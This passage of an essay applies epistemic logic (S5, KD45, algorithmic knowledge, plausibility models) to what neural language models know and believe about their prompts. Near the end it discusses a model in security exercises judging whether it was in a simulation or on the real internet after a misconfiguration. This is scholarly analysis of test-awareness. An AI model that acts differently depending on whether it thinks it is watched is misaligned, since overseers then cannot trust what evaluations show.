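The modeller chooses what counts as the local state, so one response is to choose a coarser one. For example, taking the next-token probabilities as the state would group prompts that lead to identical output. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, sketch a proof that this fails too. A transformer turns its final vector into probabilities by rescaling it, multiplying it by a matrix and applying the softmax function. These steps are all real-analytic, so it is again enough to find one setting of the weights that gives two prompts different probabilities. Hu and colleagues do this by choosing the matrix so that the two prompts have different most likely tokens. The argument about training still applies, and it still assumes exact real numbers. Under that assumption, almost surely no two prompts have the same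 output probabilities, so the coarser state doesn't group any prompts together.

Another option is to add random noise to the state, which might hide the details of the prompt that the model doesn't use. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) tested 1,536 noise settings for privacy reasons. None kept the predictions even moderately good while hiding the prompt moderately well from an attacker who knew how the noise worked. Bell did better with a redesigned transformer trained from scratch, but it predicted text somewhat less well.

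A much coarser local state does distinguish a model that has solved a problem from one that has only read it. Suppose every run contains a factoring question, and we take only the model's final answer as its local state. When the model answers 89, it knows that this answer is correct exactly when 89 is correct for every question to which it gives that answer. A model that reliably factors numbers meets this condition, while one that always answers 89 does not. But if the model wrongly answers 89 in even one run, it doesn't know that 89 is correct in any of the runs where it is. The model also no longer knows which question it was asked, because many numbers have 89 as their smaller factor. *K* now tests only whether an answer is infallible, and we could test that by marking the answers, without any theory of knowledge.

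### Grouping by closeness

Perhaps two states should count as the same when they are merely close. *TIDE* (2026) reports that in a Llama model with a billion parameters, the vectors for different numbers in the same sentence, such as 1847 and 1851, can be close together even in the final layer. If a model's states for two years barely differ, it would be natural to say that the model doesn't know which year its prompt mentions.

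But closeness is not transitive. Suppose a model has three possible states, at 0, 0.6 and 1.2 on a line, and it cannot rule out any state within 1 of its own. Let φ be a fact that is true at 0 and 0.6 but false at 1.2.

| State | Is φ true? | States not ruled out | Does it know φ? | Does it know that it knows φ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | 0, 0.6 | yes | no |
| 0.6 | yes | 0, 0.6, 1.2 | no | no |
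| 1.2 | no | 0.6, 1.2 | no | no |

At state 0 the model knows φ, because φ is true at both states it can't rule out. But at 0.6, one of those states, it doesn't know φ, so at 0 it doesn't know that it knows φ. The S5 law *K*φ → *KK*φ therefore fails. So does ¬*K*φ → *K*¬*K*φ, since at 0.6 the model doesn't know φ but can't rule out 0, where it does. Whatever it knows is still true, and its knowledge is still closed under logical consequence. We could restore transitivity by also grouping states linked by a chain of close ones, but then all three states would form one group and the model would never know φ.

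The philosopher Timothy Williamson has argued that knowledge from inexact perception behaves like this. In one of his examples, Mr Magoo looks at a distant tree and can't judge its height to the inch. If the tree is *i* + 1 inches tall, he doesn't know that it isn't *i* inches tall. Magoo knows that this margin-for-error principle applies to him, and he also knows that the tree isn't 0 inches tall. Suppose that he knows everything that follows from what he knows, and that whenever he knows something, he knows that he knows it. Then he knows that he knows the tree isn't 0 inches tall. If it were 1 inch tall, he wouldn't know that it isn't 0 inches tall, so he can conclude that it isn't 1 inch tall either. By repeating this reasoning he can rule out 2 inches, 3 inches and eventually the tree's actual height, which is absurd. Williamson concludes that one can know something without knowing that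 one knows it, although other philosophers reject the margin-for-error principle instead. *Uncertainty About Evidence* (2019) models another of Williamson's examples, in which someone looks at the minute hand of a clock, and shows that the principle still holds when the size of the margin can vary independently of the hand's position.

Halpern (2018), in *Intransitivity and Vagueness*, replies that even inexact perception is compatible with an equivalence relation. A robot might, for example, taste coffee with a sensor that gives reading 0 for 0 to 9 grains of sugar, reading 1 for 10 to 19, and so on, with an error of up to 4 grains. Two cups with the same amount of sugar can then give neighbouring readings, so the robot reports two cups as equally sweet if their readings differ by at most one. These reports are not transitive, because readings 0 and 1 count as equally sweet, as do 1 and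 2, but 0 and 2 do not. Having the same reading is still an equivalence relation. If we take the reading as the robot's local state, then a robot with reading 1 knows that the cup contains between 6 and 23 grains, and this knowledge obeys S5 even though it is inexact.

I find no comparable reason to blur a language model's knowledge of its own prompt.

Magoo needs a margin because the same tree can look slightly different to him from one glance to the next. But a language model produces the same vector every time it processes the same prompt in the same way, and the next layer uses the exact numbers in that vector.

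A tolerance would also give the wrong results about problem-solving. Suppose two short questions of the same length, ending in the same token, follow the same long text. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) proves that the distance between the model's outputs is at most *C* times the length of the question divided by the length of the shared text, where *C* is a constant for the model. So if we group outputs by closeness, the model no longer counts as knowing the answer to either question once the shared text is long enough, even if it answers both correctly. And if the vectors for two factoring questions are far from each other and from all others, the model counts as knowing both answers even if it can't factor anything.

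### Agents with small memories

*K* is much more informative about agents that can store only a little of what they observe. For example, suppose a device reads a million binary digits one at a time and has a single bit of memory, which starts at 0. If it flips the bit whenever it reads a 1, it ends up knowing whether the number of 1s is odd, but not what the last digit was. If it overwrites the bit with each new digit, it knows the last digit instead. In both cases *K* reflects what the device has worked out, because it can only end up with the right bit by keeping track as the digits arrive. A language model is more like a device that stores all million digits, which knows both facts, and every other fact about the digits, without having worked out any of them.

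For language models, *K* still identifies facts that the prompt leaves open. If the prompt mentions a coin toss but gives no clue to how the coin landed, the same prompt can occur with heads and with tails, so the model doesn't know the result, and no further computation on the prompt would reveal it. The same test applies to the Claude model that wrote that it was in a simulation. Whatever it wrote, it knew that it was on the real internet if and only if no simulation could have produced the text in its context window. To ask what a model learned in training, an engineer would have to include runs in which a different world led to different training data and weights. But as long as each prompt has a local state of its own, *K* cannot distinguish a model that has solved the problem in its prompt from one that has only read it.

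## Logical omniscience and the definitions of explicit knowledge

A language model counts as knowing the factors of any number in its prompt because *K* does not depend on how much work it takes to find them. This is a case of logical omniscience, a problem named by the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. A logically omniscient agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, however long the derivation, which is true of no person or computer.

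### Three forms of omniscience

Three different results follow from defining *K*φ as truth throughout the agent's information cell.

The agent knows every tautology, meaning every sentence that is true by its logical form alone, including those too long for any computer to check.

Knowledge in S5 is also closed under implication, so an agent that knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ must know ψ. Applied repeatedly, this law implies that an agent that knows a few axioms also knows their most obscure consequences.

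Lastly, knowledge is closed under equivalence. "The jar holds 8,633 marbles" and "The jar holds 89 × 97 marbles" are true at exactly the same points, so anyone who knows one knows the other.

Closure under equivalence is the hardest of these to get rid of. Suppose we drop the truth condition and give each agent a list of the propositions it knows. The list can leave out the proposition that is true everywhere, and it can include φ and "φ implies ψ" but not ψ. But if a proposition is a set of situations, the two sentences about marbles express the same proposition, so an agent that knows one must know the other. To let an agent know only one, we have to list sentences instead of propositions, or use a finer notion of a situation.

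Changing which points the agent can tell apart doesn't remove logical omniscience. Halpern and Pucella (2005), in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, call closure under implication and knowledge of all valid formulas inescapable features of the possible-worlds approach, because they hold for any relation between points. Grouping a model's states by closeness therefore made the laws about knowing what one knows fail, but closure still held. Closure also holds in KD45, the standard logic of belief, even though KD45 allows false beliefs.

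A network that reads a 600-digit number, the product of two primes of about 300 digits each, counts as knowing the primes, just as it did with 8,633. Yet no publicly known method could find them on today's computers in any practical amount of time. Public-key cryptography depends on this difficulty. A user publishes such a number, and anyone can encrypt a message with it, but only someone with the factors can decrypt the message efficiently. By the definition of *K*, an eavesdropper who intercepts the encrypted message knows its contents, because the encrypted text and the published number together determine them.

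*K* worked well for the dining cryptographers because their protocol withholds the information itself. *K* can't express the security of a system that gives an eavesdropper all the information in a form that takes too long to decode. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (Halpern and Pucella, 2007) cites adversaries who cannot factor large numbers as one of the standard reasons for wanting another notion of knowledge.

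The philosopher Robert Stalnaker has asked what the idealisation is for. An idealisation can leave out something with little effect, as when physicists ignore friction, but computation has a large effect in a neural network. An idealisation can also describe how an agent ought to be, but there is nothing wrong with a network that can't factor a 600-digit number. The best answer is still that *K* is a tool designers use to track which information reaches which part of a system. *Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern, Moses and Vardi, 1994) proposed a second notion of knowledge for agents that have to act on what they know.

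Schwarz argues in *Logical omniscience* that people are often less ignorant than they seem. Suppose a poor chess player makes a move that allows checkmate in two. Someone then explains that the opponent can move a bishop, that there are only two replies, and that each leads to mate. The player already had all this information but had not put it together in a form that could guide the choice of move. Schwarz calls this a problem of access rather than ignorance. If that is right, *K* may be a fair account of the information an agent has, and we need a separate account of the information it can access.

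### Partial situations, awareness and memory contents

Hector Levesque made an early attempt to avoid logical omniscience in 1984 by separating implicit from explicit belief. In his logic, a situation can make a sentence true, false, both or neither. An agent explicitly believes φ if every situation it leaves open makes φ true. It implicitly believes φ if φ is true in every ordinary possible world compatible with one of those situations. The agent need not explicitly believe "*p* or not *p*", because a situation can make *p* neither true nor false. It can also explicitly believe both *p* and "not *p* or *q*" without explicitly believing *q*, because a situation can make *p* both true and false.

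Levesque's definition makes explicit belief quick to check when a database stores a list of clauses, each of which joins basic facts or their negations with "or". To decide whether the database explicitly believes another clause, a program only has to check whether some clause on the list forms part of the new one. For example, if the list contains *p* and "not *p* or *q*", the check confirms "*p* or *r*" but gives no answer about *q*, even though *q* follows. Halpern and colleagues note that this procedure runs in polynomial time and confirms only what follows from the list, though it misses some consequences. But it needs a list of clauses, which a trained network doesn't have. There is also no obvious way to read a set of partial and contradictory situations off the network's activations.

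In *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, Fagin and Halpern (1985) proposed that one must be aware of a concept before one can have beliefs about it. In their awareness models, each state has a set *A* of formulas, and the agent explicitly knows φ if *K*φ holds and φ is in *A*. In *Awareness*, Schipper (2014) gives the example of someone who wants to buy a firm and has never thought of a lawsuit that could lower its value. The buyer's set contains no formulas about the lawsuit, so the buyer doesn't explicitly know even that there will or won't be one.

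Economists usually add the requirement that an agent is aware of a sentence exactly when it is aware of every basic fact mentioned in it. This works for agents that lack a concept, but not for agents that have the concepts and haven't computed what follows. A network that reads a sudoku is presumably aware of basic facts such as "the top left cell contains a 7", if it is aware of anything. The requirement then makes it aware of every sentence built from such facts, including the one that states the solution. *K* holds of that sentence, so the network counts as explicitly knowing the solution before it has computed it.

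We could drop the requirement and let *A* be any set of sentences, but then explicit knowledge would depend almost entirely on *A*. A language model with a separate state for each prompt knows every truth that its prompt determines. So when the prompt determines whether a sentence is true, the model explicitly knows the sentence exactly when it is true and in *A*. *K* then adds only the condition that the sentence is true, and we still have to find out which sentences belong in *A*.

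Alechina and Logan do not use *K*. The modeller fixes a translation from the contents of memory locations into literals, which are basic facts or their negations, and the agent believes exactly the literals that its memory translates into. If a location holds the output of a temperature sensor, the value 20 might translate into "it is 20 °C outside", or every value above 20 into "it is warm". If the sensor fails and the location is empty, the agent has no belief about the temperature. The translation does not depend on the actual weather, so beliefs can be false, and an agent with two sensors can believe a fact and its negation at once.

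The beliefs we ascribe to the two-sensor controller depend on how we translate its stored values. We could translate the pair (0, 1) into "there is an obstacle", since that is what it indicates. But if the designer wrongly thought that each sensor detected obstacles on its own, it would be natural to translate each 1 into "there is an obstacle" and each 0 into "there is no obstacle". At (0, 1), the controller would then believe both. Both translations meet the definition. For a designed machine, the way the rest of the program uses each location can help us choose between them, but for a network we first have to discover what the locations are.

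Where programmers do write the beliefs themselves, the method works well. Alechina and Logan describe a robot vacuum cleaner whose program lists its beliefs and goals explicitly. An automated theorem prover showed that if the robot starts in room 1 with a charged battery and wants both rooms clean, then after three rounds of its program it is guaranteed to believe that both are clean. (The theorem concerns the robot's beliefs. Whether the floors are clean depends on whether sucking up dirt works as the program assumes.)

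Another way to avoid omniscience is to keep the truth condition and add worlds that break the laws of logic. In an impossible-worlds model, the agent knows φ if φ is true at every world it leaves open, possible or impossible. Any set of sentences can be the set of truths at an impossible world, even a set that contains "*p* and *q*" but neither *p* nor *q*. The agent can know a theory's axioms without knowing one of its theorems, because it can leave open an impossible world where the axioms are true and the theorem isn't.

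These definitions differ less than they seem to. Halpern and Pucella present a theorem that covers all these kinds of model except Levesque's. For any finite set of sentences, however incoherent, each kind has a model in which the agent knows exactly those sentences. In the awareness model, the agent considers no situation possible, so *K* holds trivially of everything, and *A* is the chosen set. If we require the agent to consider at least one situation possible, awareness models become more restrictive, because all the known sentences must then be true together in some situation. Lists of sentences remain as unrestricted as before. The form of the definition therefore hardly limits what an agent can know, and what it knows depends on how we choose the set.

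### Algorithmic knowledge

Halpern and colleagues define explicit knowledge in terms of a computation, which is at least something every network performs. They split the agent's local state into a local algorithm and local data. The algorithm takes a formula φ and the local data as input, always halts, and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent has algorithmic knowledge of φ, written *X*φ, if its algorithm returns "Yes". "No" means that the agent doesn't know φ to be true, rather than that φ is false, and "?" means that the agent can't work out whether it knows φ.

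Halpern and colleagues require the algorithm to be part of the agent's local state, so that the state determines which algorithm the agent uses. Suppose one algorithm always returns "Yes" and another always returns "No". For any formula φ at any point, one of them correctly answers whether *K*φ holds, and almost any agent could run both. But we wouldn't say that the agent can compute whether it knows φ unless it also knows which of the two to use.

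The division between data and algorithm also separates two ways of being an expert. A good blackjack player may remember cards from earlier rounds, which gives them more data than a novice, and may also have a better method for deciding whether to draw another card. But the line between the two isn't always clear. A cryptographic key can count as data or as part of the decryption procedure. In a neural network, the weights look like the algorithm and the activations like the data, but if the network has memorised the capital of France, that fact is stored in the weights.

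Halpern and colleagues define two virtues of a local algorithm:

- It is sound if "Yes" implies that *K*φ holds and "No" implies that *K*φ doesn't hold, for every formula and at every point where the agent uses it.
- It is complete if it always returns "Yes" or "No".

Soundness is easy to achieve on its own, because an algorithm that always returns "?" never gives a wrong answer. But if an algorithm is both sound and complete, *X*φ holds exactly when *K*φ does, and logical omniscience returns in full. A network with such an algorithm would have to factor the 600-digit number. Halpern and colleagues therefore also define completeness for a limited set of formulas and local data, which is enough if a program only ever tests its knowledge of a few facts.

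Without soundness, an algorithm can return "Yes" when φ is false, so Halpern and colleagues say that *X*φ, as they define it, is really a notion of belief. Pucella concedes the same point in a footnote to *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* but keeps the word "knowledge" to match the literature. Pucella also shows why an engineer might want both *K* and *X* in one requirement. In a secure protocol, Alice should know (*K*) that an adversary cannot compute (*X*) her secret.

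### What the two-sensor controller believes

The controller has no algorithm for answering questions, but its braking suggests one. Let φ be "there is an obstacle", and suppose the algorithm answers φ with "Yes" if the first reading is 1 and "No" if it is 0, and returns "?" for all other formulas. Whether each answer is right depends on what the controller knows in the sense of *K*, which depends on whether it stores both readings or only the first.

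| Readings | Obstacle? | Answer | If it stores both readings | If it stores only the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | no | No | right | right |
| (0, 1) | yes | No | wrong: it knows φ | right |
| (1, 0) | yes | Yes | right | wrong: it doesn't know φ |
| (1, 1) | no | Yes | wrong: φ is false | wrong: φ is false |

If the controller stores both readings, the algorithm is unsound for both "Yes" and "No". At (1, 1) it returns "Yes" although the road is clear, and at (0, 1) it returns "No" although the controller knows of the obstacle. Returning "?" instead of "No" would remove the unsoundness at (0, 1), because "?" is never wrong, but the vehicle would still hit the obstacle.

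If the controller stores only the first reading, the errors occur in different cases. "No" is now right at (0, 1), because this controller doesn't know of the obstacle. "Yes" is wrong at (1, 0) even though there is an obstacle. The same stored reading also occurs on a clear road, so the controller's belief is true only by luck.

*X* describes the controller's behavior much better than *K* does. The controller brakes exactly when *X*φ holds, and at (1, 1) we can say it brakes because it falsely believes something is in the way. But we chose the algorithm to fit the braking. We could equally well interpret the same circuit as answering "Is the first reading 1?", and for that question it is sound and complete. Whether the controller has an unsound belief about obstacles or sound knowledge of a sensor therefore depends on which sentence we attach to the circuit's output, and the definition of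 *X* doesn't determine which sentence to use.

A designer can avoid the ambiguity by building a better circuit. If the controller stores both readings, an algorithm that compares them and returns "Yes" to φ when they differ and "No" when they match is sound and complete for φ. If the brake were connected to that circuit, the vehicle would stop for every obstacle.

### How long the agent has

Halpern and colleagues assume that the local algorithm returns its answer within one round, the basic unit of time in a run, no matter how many machine instructions the algorithm needs. They recommend spreading longer computations over several states. Alechina and Logan propose a similar limit for programs that derive new beliefs by applying rules. A modeller who looks at the agent's state every ten minutes can reasonably credit the agent with whatever its rules can derive in that time, but not with conclusions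 that its rules would never reach.

Soysal's *An Algorithmic Impossible-Worlds Model of Belief and Knowledge* (2023) builds a time limit into the definition of belief. An agent believes φ if its local algorithm returns "Yes" within a small threshold ε. Knowledge requires at least that the answer also be correct, and Soysal allows for further conditions. Suppose Ola has never thought about the number 38,624. She still knows that it is composite, because it is even and she would say so at once. If she needed three weeks to decide whether 38,629 is prime, she wouldn't already believe the answer. Soysal sets ε at a few seconds but lets it vary with the context in which we ascribe the belief.

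Soysal's model uses impossible worlds. The worlds that Ola leaves open are those that agree with every answer she can easily compute, so she believes what is true at all of them. Schwarz objects that impossible worlds misdescribe cases like the chess player who overlooks the mate. In an impossible world where the player's move is safe, perhaps the bishop can't move there, or perhaps its move poses no threat, but neither describes what the player had in mind. This objection need not defeat Soysal's model, because the algorithm and the threshold determine what Ola believes and the worlds only have to match those beliefs. Someone who wants to find out what a network believes can therefore ignore the worlds and study the algorithm.

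A threshold in seconds is awkward for machines because the same network would gain beliefs whenever its owner moved it to faster chips. Counting steps of computation avoids this, but the engineer still has to decide how many to allow.

### Whose algorithm?

With a language model, the most cautious choice is a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token. An engineer can add a yes-or-no question to the prompt and see which answer is more probable. This differs slightly from the setup of Halpern and colleagues, whose algorithm receives the formula separately from the data. A language model receives both as one text, so the question changes the model's local state, and a different wording may produce a different answer.

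The engineer could instead count a long chain of reasoning as the algorithm. The number of layers limits how many steps a model can perform in sequence in one pass, but the model can write down intermediate results and use them in later passes. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, tested how much the extra steps matter. They could extend their model's reasoning by suppressing the stop and appending the word "Wait", which sometimes led the model to correct itself. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, this raised its score from 50% to 57%.

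The weights and the problems were the same in both conditions, but for at least 7% of the problems, the model gave the right answer only when it was forced to keep reasoning. It believed the right answer to those problems if its algorithm includes the extra steps, but a wrong answer or none if the algorithm ends where the model would stop by itself.

Another candidate is a classifier that the observer trains to read facts from the network's activations. For the two-sensor controller, an engineer could connect the memory to a separate device that compares the two readings and correctly signals every obstacle. The device would be sound and complete, but the controller would still hit obstacles. Under Halpern and colleagues' definition, the controller gains no algorithmic knowledge, because the comparison is the engineer's own algorithm run on the controller's data and isn't part of the controller's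 local state.

The more powerful the classifier, the greater the danger that it computes the answer itself. Since a language model's final vector almost always determines its prompt, a powerful enough classifier could recover a number in the prompt from the vector and factor it. Its success would then be evidence of the classifier's arithmetic rather than the model's. A very simple classifier can compute less, but even it might perform the comparison missing from the controller, which takes only a few logic gates.

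Classifiers and language models also make mistakes, and language models usually pick their answers partly at random. Halpern and Pucella extended algorithmic knowledge to such cases in 2005. They treat the random choices as an extra input, so that the algorithm gives a definite answer for each sequence of coin tosses. They treat a "Yes" from an unsound algorithm as evidence for φ. Even strong evidence need not make φ probable. Suppose a classifier returns "Yes" for 99% of the prompts where a fact holds and 1% of those where it doesn't, and the fact holds for one prompt in a thousand. Among 100,000 prompts, it returns "Yes" for 99 of the 100 where the fact holds and for 999 of the others, so only about 9% of its "Yes" answers are correct.

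Halpern and colleagues introduced explicit knowledge because agents have to act on what they know, which suggests choosing the algorithm that the action depends on. For the controller, that is the circuit that works the brake. For the Cruise car, it is whatever the driving software computed from the images before the car started moving again, even if an investigator could later compute more from them. For a language model's final answer, it is the whole chain of reasoning. But each word in that chain is also an output, and the model computes it in a single pass over the text so far. The same model can therefore have different explicit beliefs depending on which output we want to explain. These beliefs can also be inconsistent, because the definition of *X* allows an algorithm to return "Yes" to both φ and its negation.

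## Belief in modal logic: KD45 and plausibility models

Logicians usually model idealised belief with KD45. In this logic, an agent can be wrong about the world, but it never believes both a sentence and its negation, and it is never wrong about what it believes.

### The KD45 axioms

KD45 models consist of points with arrows between them. An arrow from *x* to *y* means that an agent at *x* considers *y* possible. The agent believes φ at *x*, written *B*φ, if φ is true at every point that *x* has an arrow to. The arrows together make up the accessibility relation, and most of the axioms match a condition on it. van Ditmarsch, Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Hypergraph Semantics for Doxastic Logics*, list the pairs:

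| Axiom | Meaning | Condition on the arrows |
|---|---|---|
| K: *B*φ ∧ *B*(φ → ψ) → *B*ψ | beliefs are closed under implication | none |
| D: ¬*B*(φ ∧ ¬φ) | the agent believes no contradiction | serial: every point has at least one arrow |
| 4: *B*φ → *BB*φ | the agent believes that it believes φ | transitive: if *x* → *y* and *y* → *z*, then *x* → *z* |
| 5: ¬*B*φ → *B*¬*B*φ | the agent believes that it does not believe φ | Euclidean: if *x* → *y* and *x* → *z*, then *y* → *z* |

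Axiom K holds however we draw the arrows, so KD45 agents are logically omniscient. Axiom D needs a serial relation because an agent at a point with no arrows would believe everything, including contradictions. Axiom 4 follows from transitivity. If φ is true at every point one arrow away, it is also true at every point two arrows away, because those points are also one arrow away. Axiom 5 follows from the Euclidean condition. Suppose φ is false at some point *z* that *x* has an arrow to. Every point that *x* has an arrow to also has an arrow to *z*, so the agent does not believe φ at any of them.

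The relation behind *K* meets all three conditions and is also reflexive, so whatever an agent knows is true. KD45 drops reflexivity, so a point need not have an arrow to itself. An agent can therefore rule out the actual situation.

### A false belief about an obstacle

KD45 lets us say that the two-sensor controller brakes at (1, 1), where the road is clear, because it falsely believes there is an obstacle. In the model, (1, 1) has a single arrow, to (1, 0), whose only arrow is to itself. Similarly, (0, 1) has a single arrow, to (0, 0), whose only arrow is to itself. These arrows are serial, transitive and Euclidean, as KD45 requires. The controller therefore believes there is an obstacle at (1, 1) and believes the way is clear at (0, 1), so its beliefs match its braking.

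But the second sensor reads 0 at (1, 0), so at (1, 1) the controller also believes that its second sensor reads 0, although it has stored a 1 for that sensor. Changing the arrows would not fix this, because obstacles occur only at (0, 1) and (1, 0), where the readings differ. At (1, 1), any controller that believes there is an obstacle must therefore also believe that its readings differ, although it has stored two 1s.

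Unlike a person who misremembers their own notes, this controller has no step in which it could misread anything. It never uses the second reading. The natural description is that it believes there is an obstacle and has no opinion about the second sensor, but closure forbids this. The controller believes that the first reading is 1, and also that an obstacle is present exactly when the readings differ, since this is true at every point. If it also believes there is an obstacle, it must believe that the second reading is not 1.

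Ascribed knowledge makes the conflict worse. On the usual view, knowing implies believing. Logicians write this as the bridge principle *K*φ → *B*φ, which corresponds to the condition that arrows never leave the agent's information cell. The controller knows that its second sensor reads 1, because it has stored that reading. By the bridge principle it also believes this, so it can't consistently believe that the sensor reads 0.

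van Ditmarsch and colleagues combine the bridge principle with two more, that agents know what they believe and know what they don't believe. They prove that under all three principles, the arrows for belief determine the information cells. Two points share a cell exactly when a chain of arrows connects them, whichever way the arrows point. The arrows we gave the controller connect (1, 0) with (1, 1), and (0, 0) with (0, 1). Those are the cells of a controller that stores only the first reading. So anyone who accepts the three principles and wants the false belief has to treat the second reading as if it were not in memory.

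One could reject the bridge principle instead, since it would be surprising if a machine believed everything an observer can infer from its state. But then an engineer who proves that the controller knows of an obstacle learns nothing about whether it believes there is one.

### Plausibility models and revision

People act on assumptions that they are prepared to give up, such as that the corridor is clear or that the car is where they parked it. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part I*, take beliefs to be the consequences of such assumptions. They start from an interpreted system and rank the points in each information cell by plausibility. The agent knows what is true throughout its cell, and in the simplest version it believes what is true at the most plausible points of the cell. (In the general definition, a plausibility measure gives every set of points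 a value on some scale, which need not be numerical. The agent believes φ if it knows that φ is more plausible than ¬φ.)

One of their examples is the full adder, a circuit of five gates that adds three binary digits. Given 1, 0 and 1, it should output 0 and carry 1. Suppose a technician sees it output 1 and carry 0. She knows that something is broken. A fault in the first XOR gate would explain both errors, but so would simultaneous faults in the second XOR gate and either the OR gate or the second AND gate. If explanations with fewer faults are more plausible, she believes, but doesn't know, that the first XOR gate is broken and everything else works.

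Rankings also determine what the technician would believe if she learned more. An agent believes φ conditional on ψ if φ is true at the most plausible points in its cell where ψ is true. Conditional on the first XOR gate working, the technician believes that the second is broken, because both of the two-fault explanations include that fault. If she tests the first gate and finds that it works, she comes to believe outright that the second is broken.

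In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*, Friedman and Halpern describe how beliefs about faults change in general. When an observation fits some of the explanations the agent finds most plausible, the agent keeps those and drops the rest. When it fits none of them, the agent replaces them all with explanations that involve more faults. In both cases the agent only removes the runs that the observation excludes and leaves the ranking of the others unchanged. Friedman and Halpern call this conditioning, by analogy with probability. This step-by-step rule requires that the agent always knows what time it is and never forgets anything.

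The best-known rules for revising beliefs are the AGM postulates, which Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published in 1985. Camargo (2026) explains them in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*. An agent that revises by a sentence then believes it. If the sentence is compatible with its old beliefs, the agent keeps them all and adds only what follows from them and the sentence. The new beliefs are consistent unless the sentence is a contradiction. The wording of the sentence makes no difference, so someone who learns that a jar holds 89 × 97 marbles must revise her beliefs as if she had learned that it holds 8,633. Baltag and Smets (2006), in *Conditional Doxastic Models*, give a logic of conditional belief and show that their models are equivalent to an epistemic version of AGM. *A qualitative theory of dynamic interactive belief revision* (2008) builds revision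 on plausibility models that also include knowledge.

Arrows alone don't provide for belief revision. Belardinelli and Zhang (2026), in *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, give the example of Alice, who believes that she locked her office door until Bob tells her it was open. If Alice has arrows only to points where the door is shut, and Bob's news deletes those points, she has no arrows left and therefore believes everything. In a plausibility model, the points where the door is open are already in the model but ranked as less plausible. Bob's news moves them to the top, and Alice's beliefs stay consistent.

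### Why belief collapses into truth

In their second paper, Friedman and Halpern assume that the ranking covers exactly the points in the agent's information cell and that it depends only on the agent's local state. The first assumption yields the bridge principle, since whatever is true throughout a cell is true at its most plausible points.

Now suppose the local state settles φ, meaning that φ is true at all points in the cell or at none of them.

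1. If φ is true, it is true throughout the cell, including at the most plausible points. So the agent believes φ.
2. If φ is false, it is false throughout the cell. So the agent believes ¬φ and does not believe φ.

For facts that the local state settles, *B*φ and *K*φ therefore both hold exactly when φ is true. This argument assumes only that the plausibility ranking makes some point in the cell most plausible, so no such ranking can give the agent a false belief about a settled fact or leave it without an opinion.

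If the controller stores both readings, each of its cells at time 1 contains one point, so its state identifies the point. At (1, 1) the only point it can rank is (1, 1), where the way is clear, so it believes the way is clear but brakes. At (0, 1) it believes there is an obstacle but drives into it. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues prove a version of this result for KD45 models in which arrows connect only points that agree on an agent's local variables. In such models, the agent believes any statement about its own variables exactly when the statement is true. "The readings differ" is such a statement, and in our system it is true exactly when there is an obstacle.

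To give the controller a false belief, a modeller can base the cells on the first reading alone. Each cell then has two points, and the modeller can rank (1, 0) above (1, 1) and (0, 0) above (0, 1).

| Readings | Obstacle? | Belief if cells use both readings | Belief if cells use only the first | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | no | clear | clear | does not brake |
| (0, 1) | yes | obstacle | clear | does not brake |
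| (1, 0) | yes | obstacle | obstacle | brakes |
| (1, 1) | no | clear | obstacle | brakes |

The beliefs in the fourth column match the braking exactly. The cells they are based on are also correct for a controller that stores only the first reading. But for the controller that stores both readings, the modeller got the desired answer by leaving part of the controller's memory out of its local state. If the ranking were reversed, either controller would believe that the way is clear whenever it brakes.

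Language models are in the same position as the controller that stores both readings. With exact arithmetic, almost every model has a different local state for each prompt, so its state determines everything the prompt determines. The theory therefore implies that a model that answers 91 to a factoring question still believes the correct answer, 89. It also implies that the model can't have a false belief about the solution to a sudoku in its prompt, or about what the prompt's third sentence was. Friedman and Halpern designed their theory for agents that lack information rather than computation, so these implications aren't a mistake in it.

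### Where the ranking comes from

Wiebe van der Hoek and Michael Wooldridge have complained that the accessibility relations in many logics for software agents are ungrounded. The modeller stipulates which points the agent considers possible, but nothing connects these relations to the states of a running program. An engineer who receives a KD45 model of a controller therefore cannot check it against the controller. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues make the related point that a model made of points and accessibility relations doesn't itself describe what a possible world is.

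This complaint does not apply to *K*, because a program can compute the information cells once the modeller has fixed the runs and the local states. Plausibility models use the same cells but also need a ranking. Friedman and Halpern describe the ranking as subjective, meaning that it expresses the agent's own estimate, and say that its source depends on the application.

The technician's ranking follows from a simple assumption about the circuit. If each of *n* components fails independently with probability ε, a given set of *k* faults has probability εᵏ(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. As ε approaches zero, an explanation with fewer faults becomes arbitrarily many times more probable than one with more. So a technician who knows only that faults are rare and independent has a reason to rank explanations by the number of faults.

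Suppose the controller's sensors rarely both read 1 on real roads, so that an obstacle is more likely than not whenever the first sensor reads 1. An engineer could similarly use this to rank (1, 0) above (1, 1). But the ranking would describe the roads, so the controller's beliefs, like its ascribed knowledge, could change without any change to its circuit.

A language model at least assigns its own probabilities to possible next tokens. We can ask it a question and use the probabilities of the possible answers as its plausibility ranking. This seems a more promising basis than the frequencies of obstacles, if the probabilities behave like degrees of belief.

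### Simulated or real

Plausibility models work much better for facts that the input leaves open. In the security exercises that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, for example, the instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. If the modeller treats it as possible that a simulation could send a model the same text, the model's state doesn't determine whether it is in a simulation. The collapse argument then doesn't apply, and the model can have a false belief about this.

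The ranking determines how much evidence the model needs before it changes its belief. Suppose we count surprises, as the technician counts faults. A real internet connection counts as three surprises, because the instructions ruled it out, and each realistic detail that a simulation would have to copy counts as one. The model should still believe that it is in a simulation after two such details, but should believe that it is on the real internet after four.

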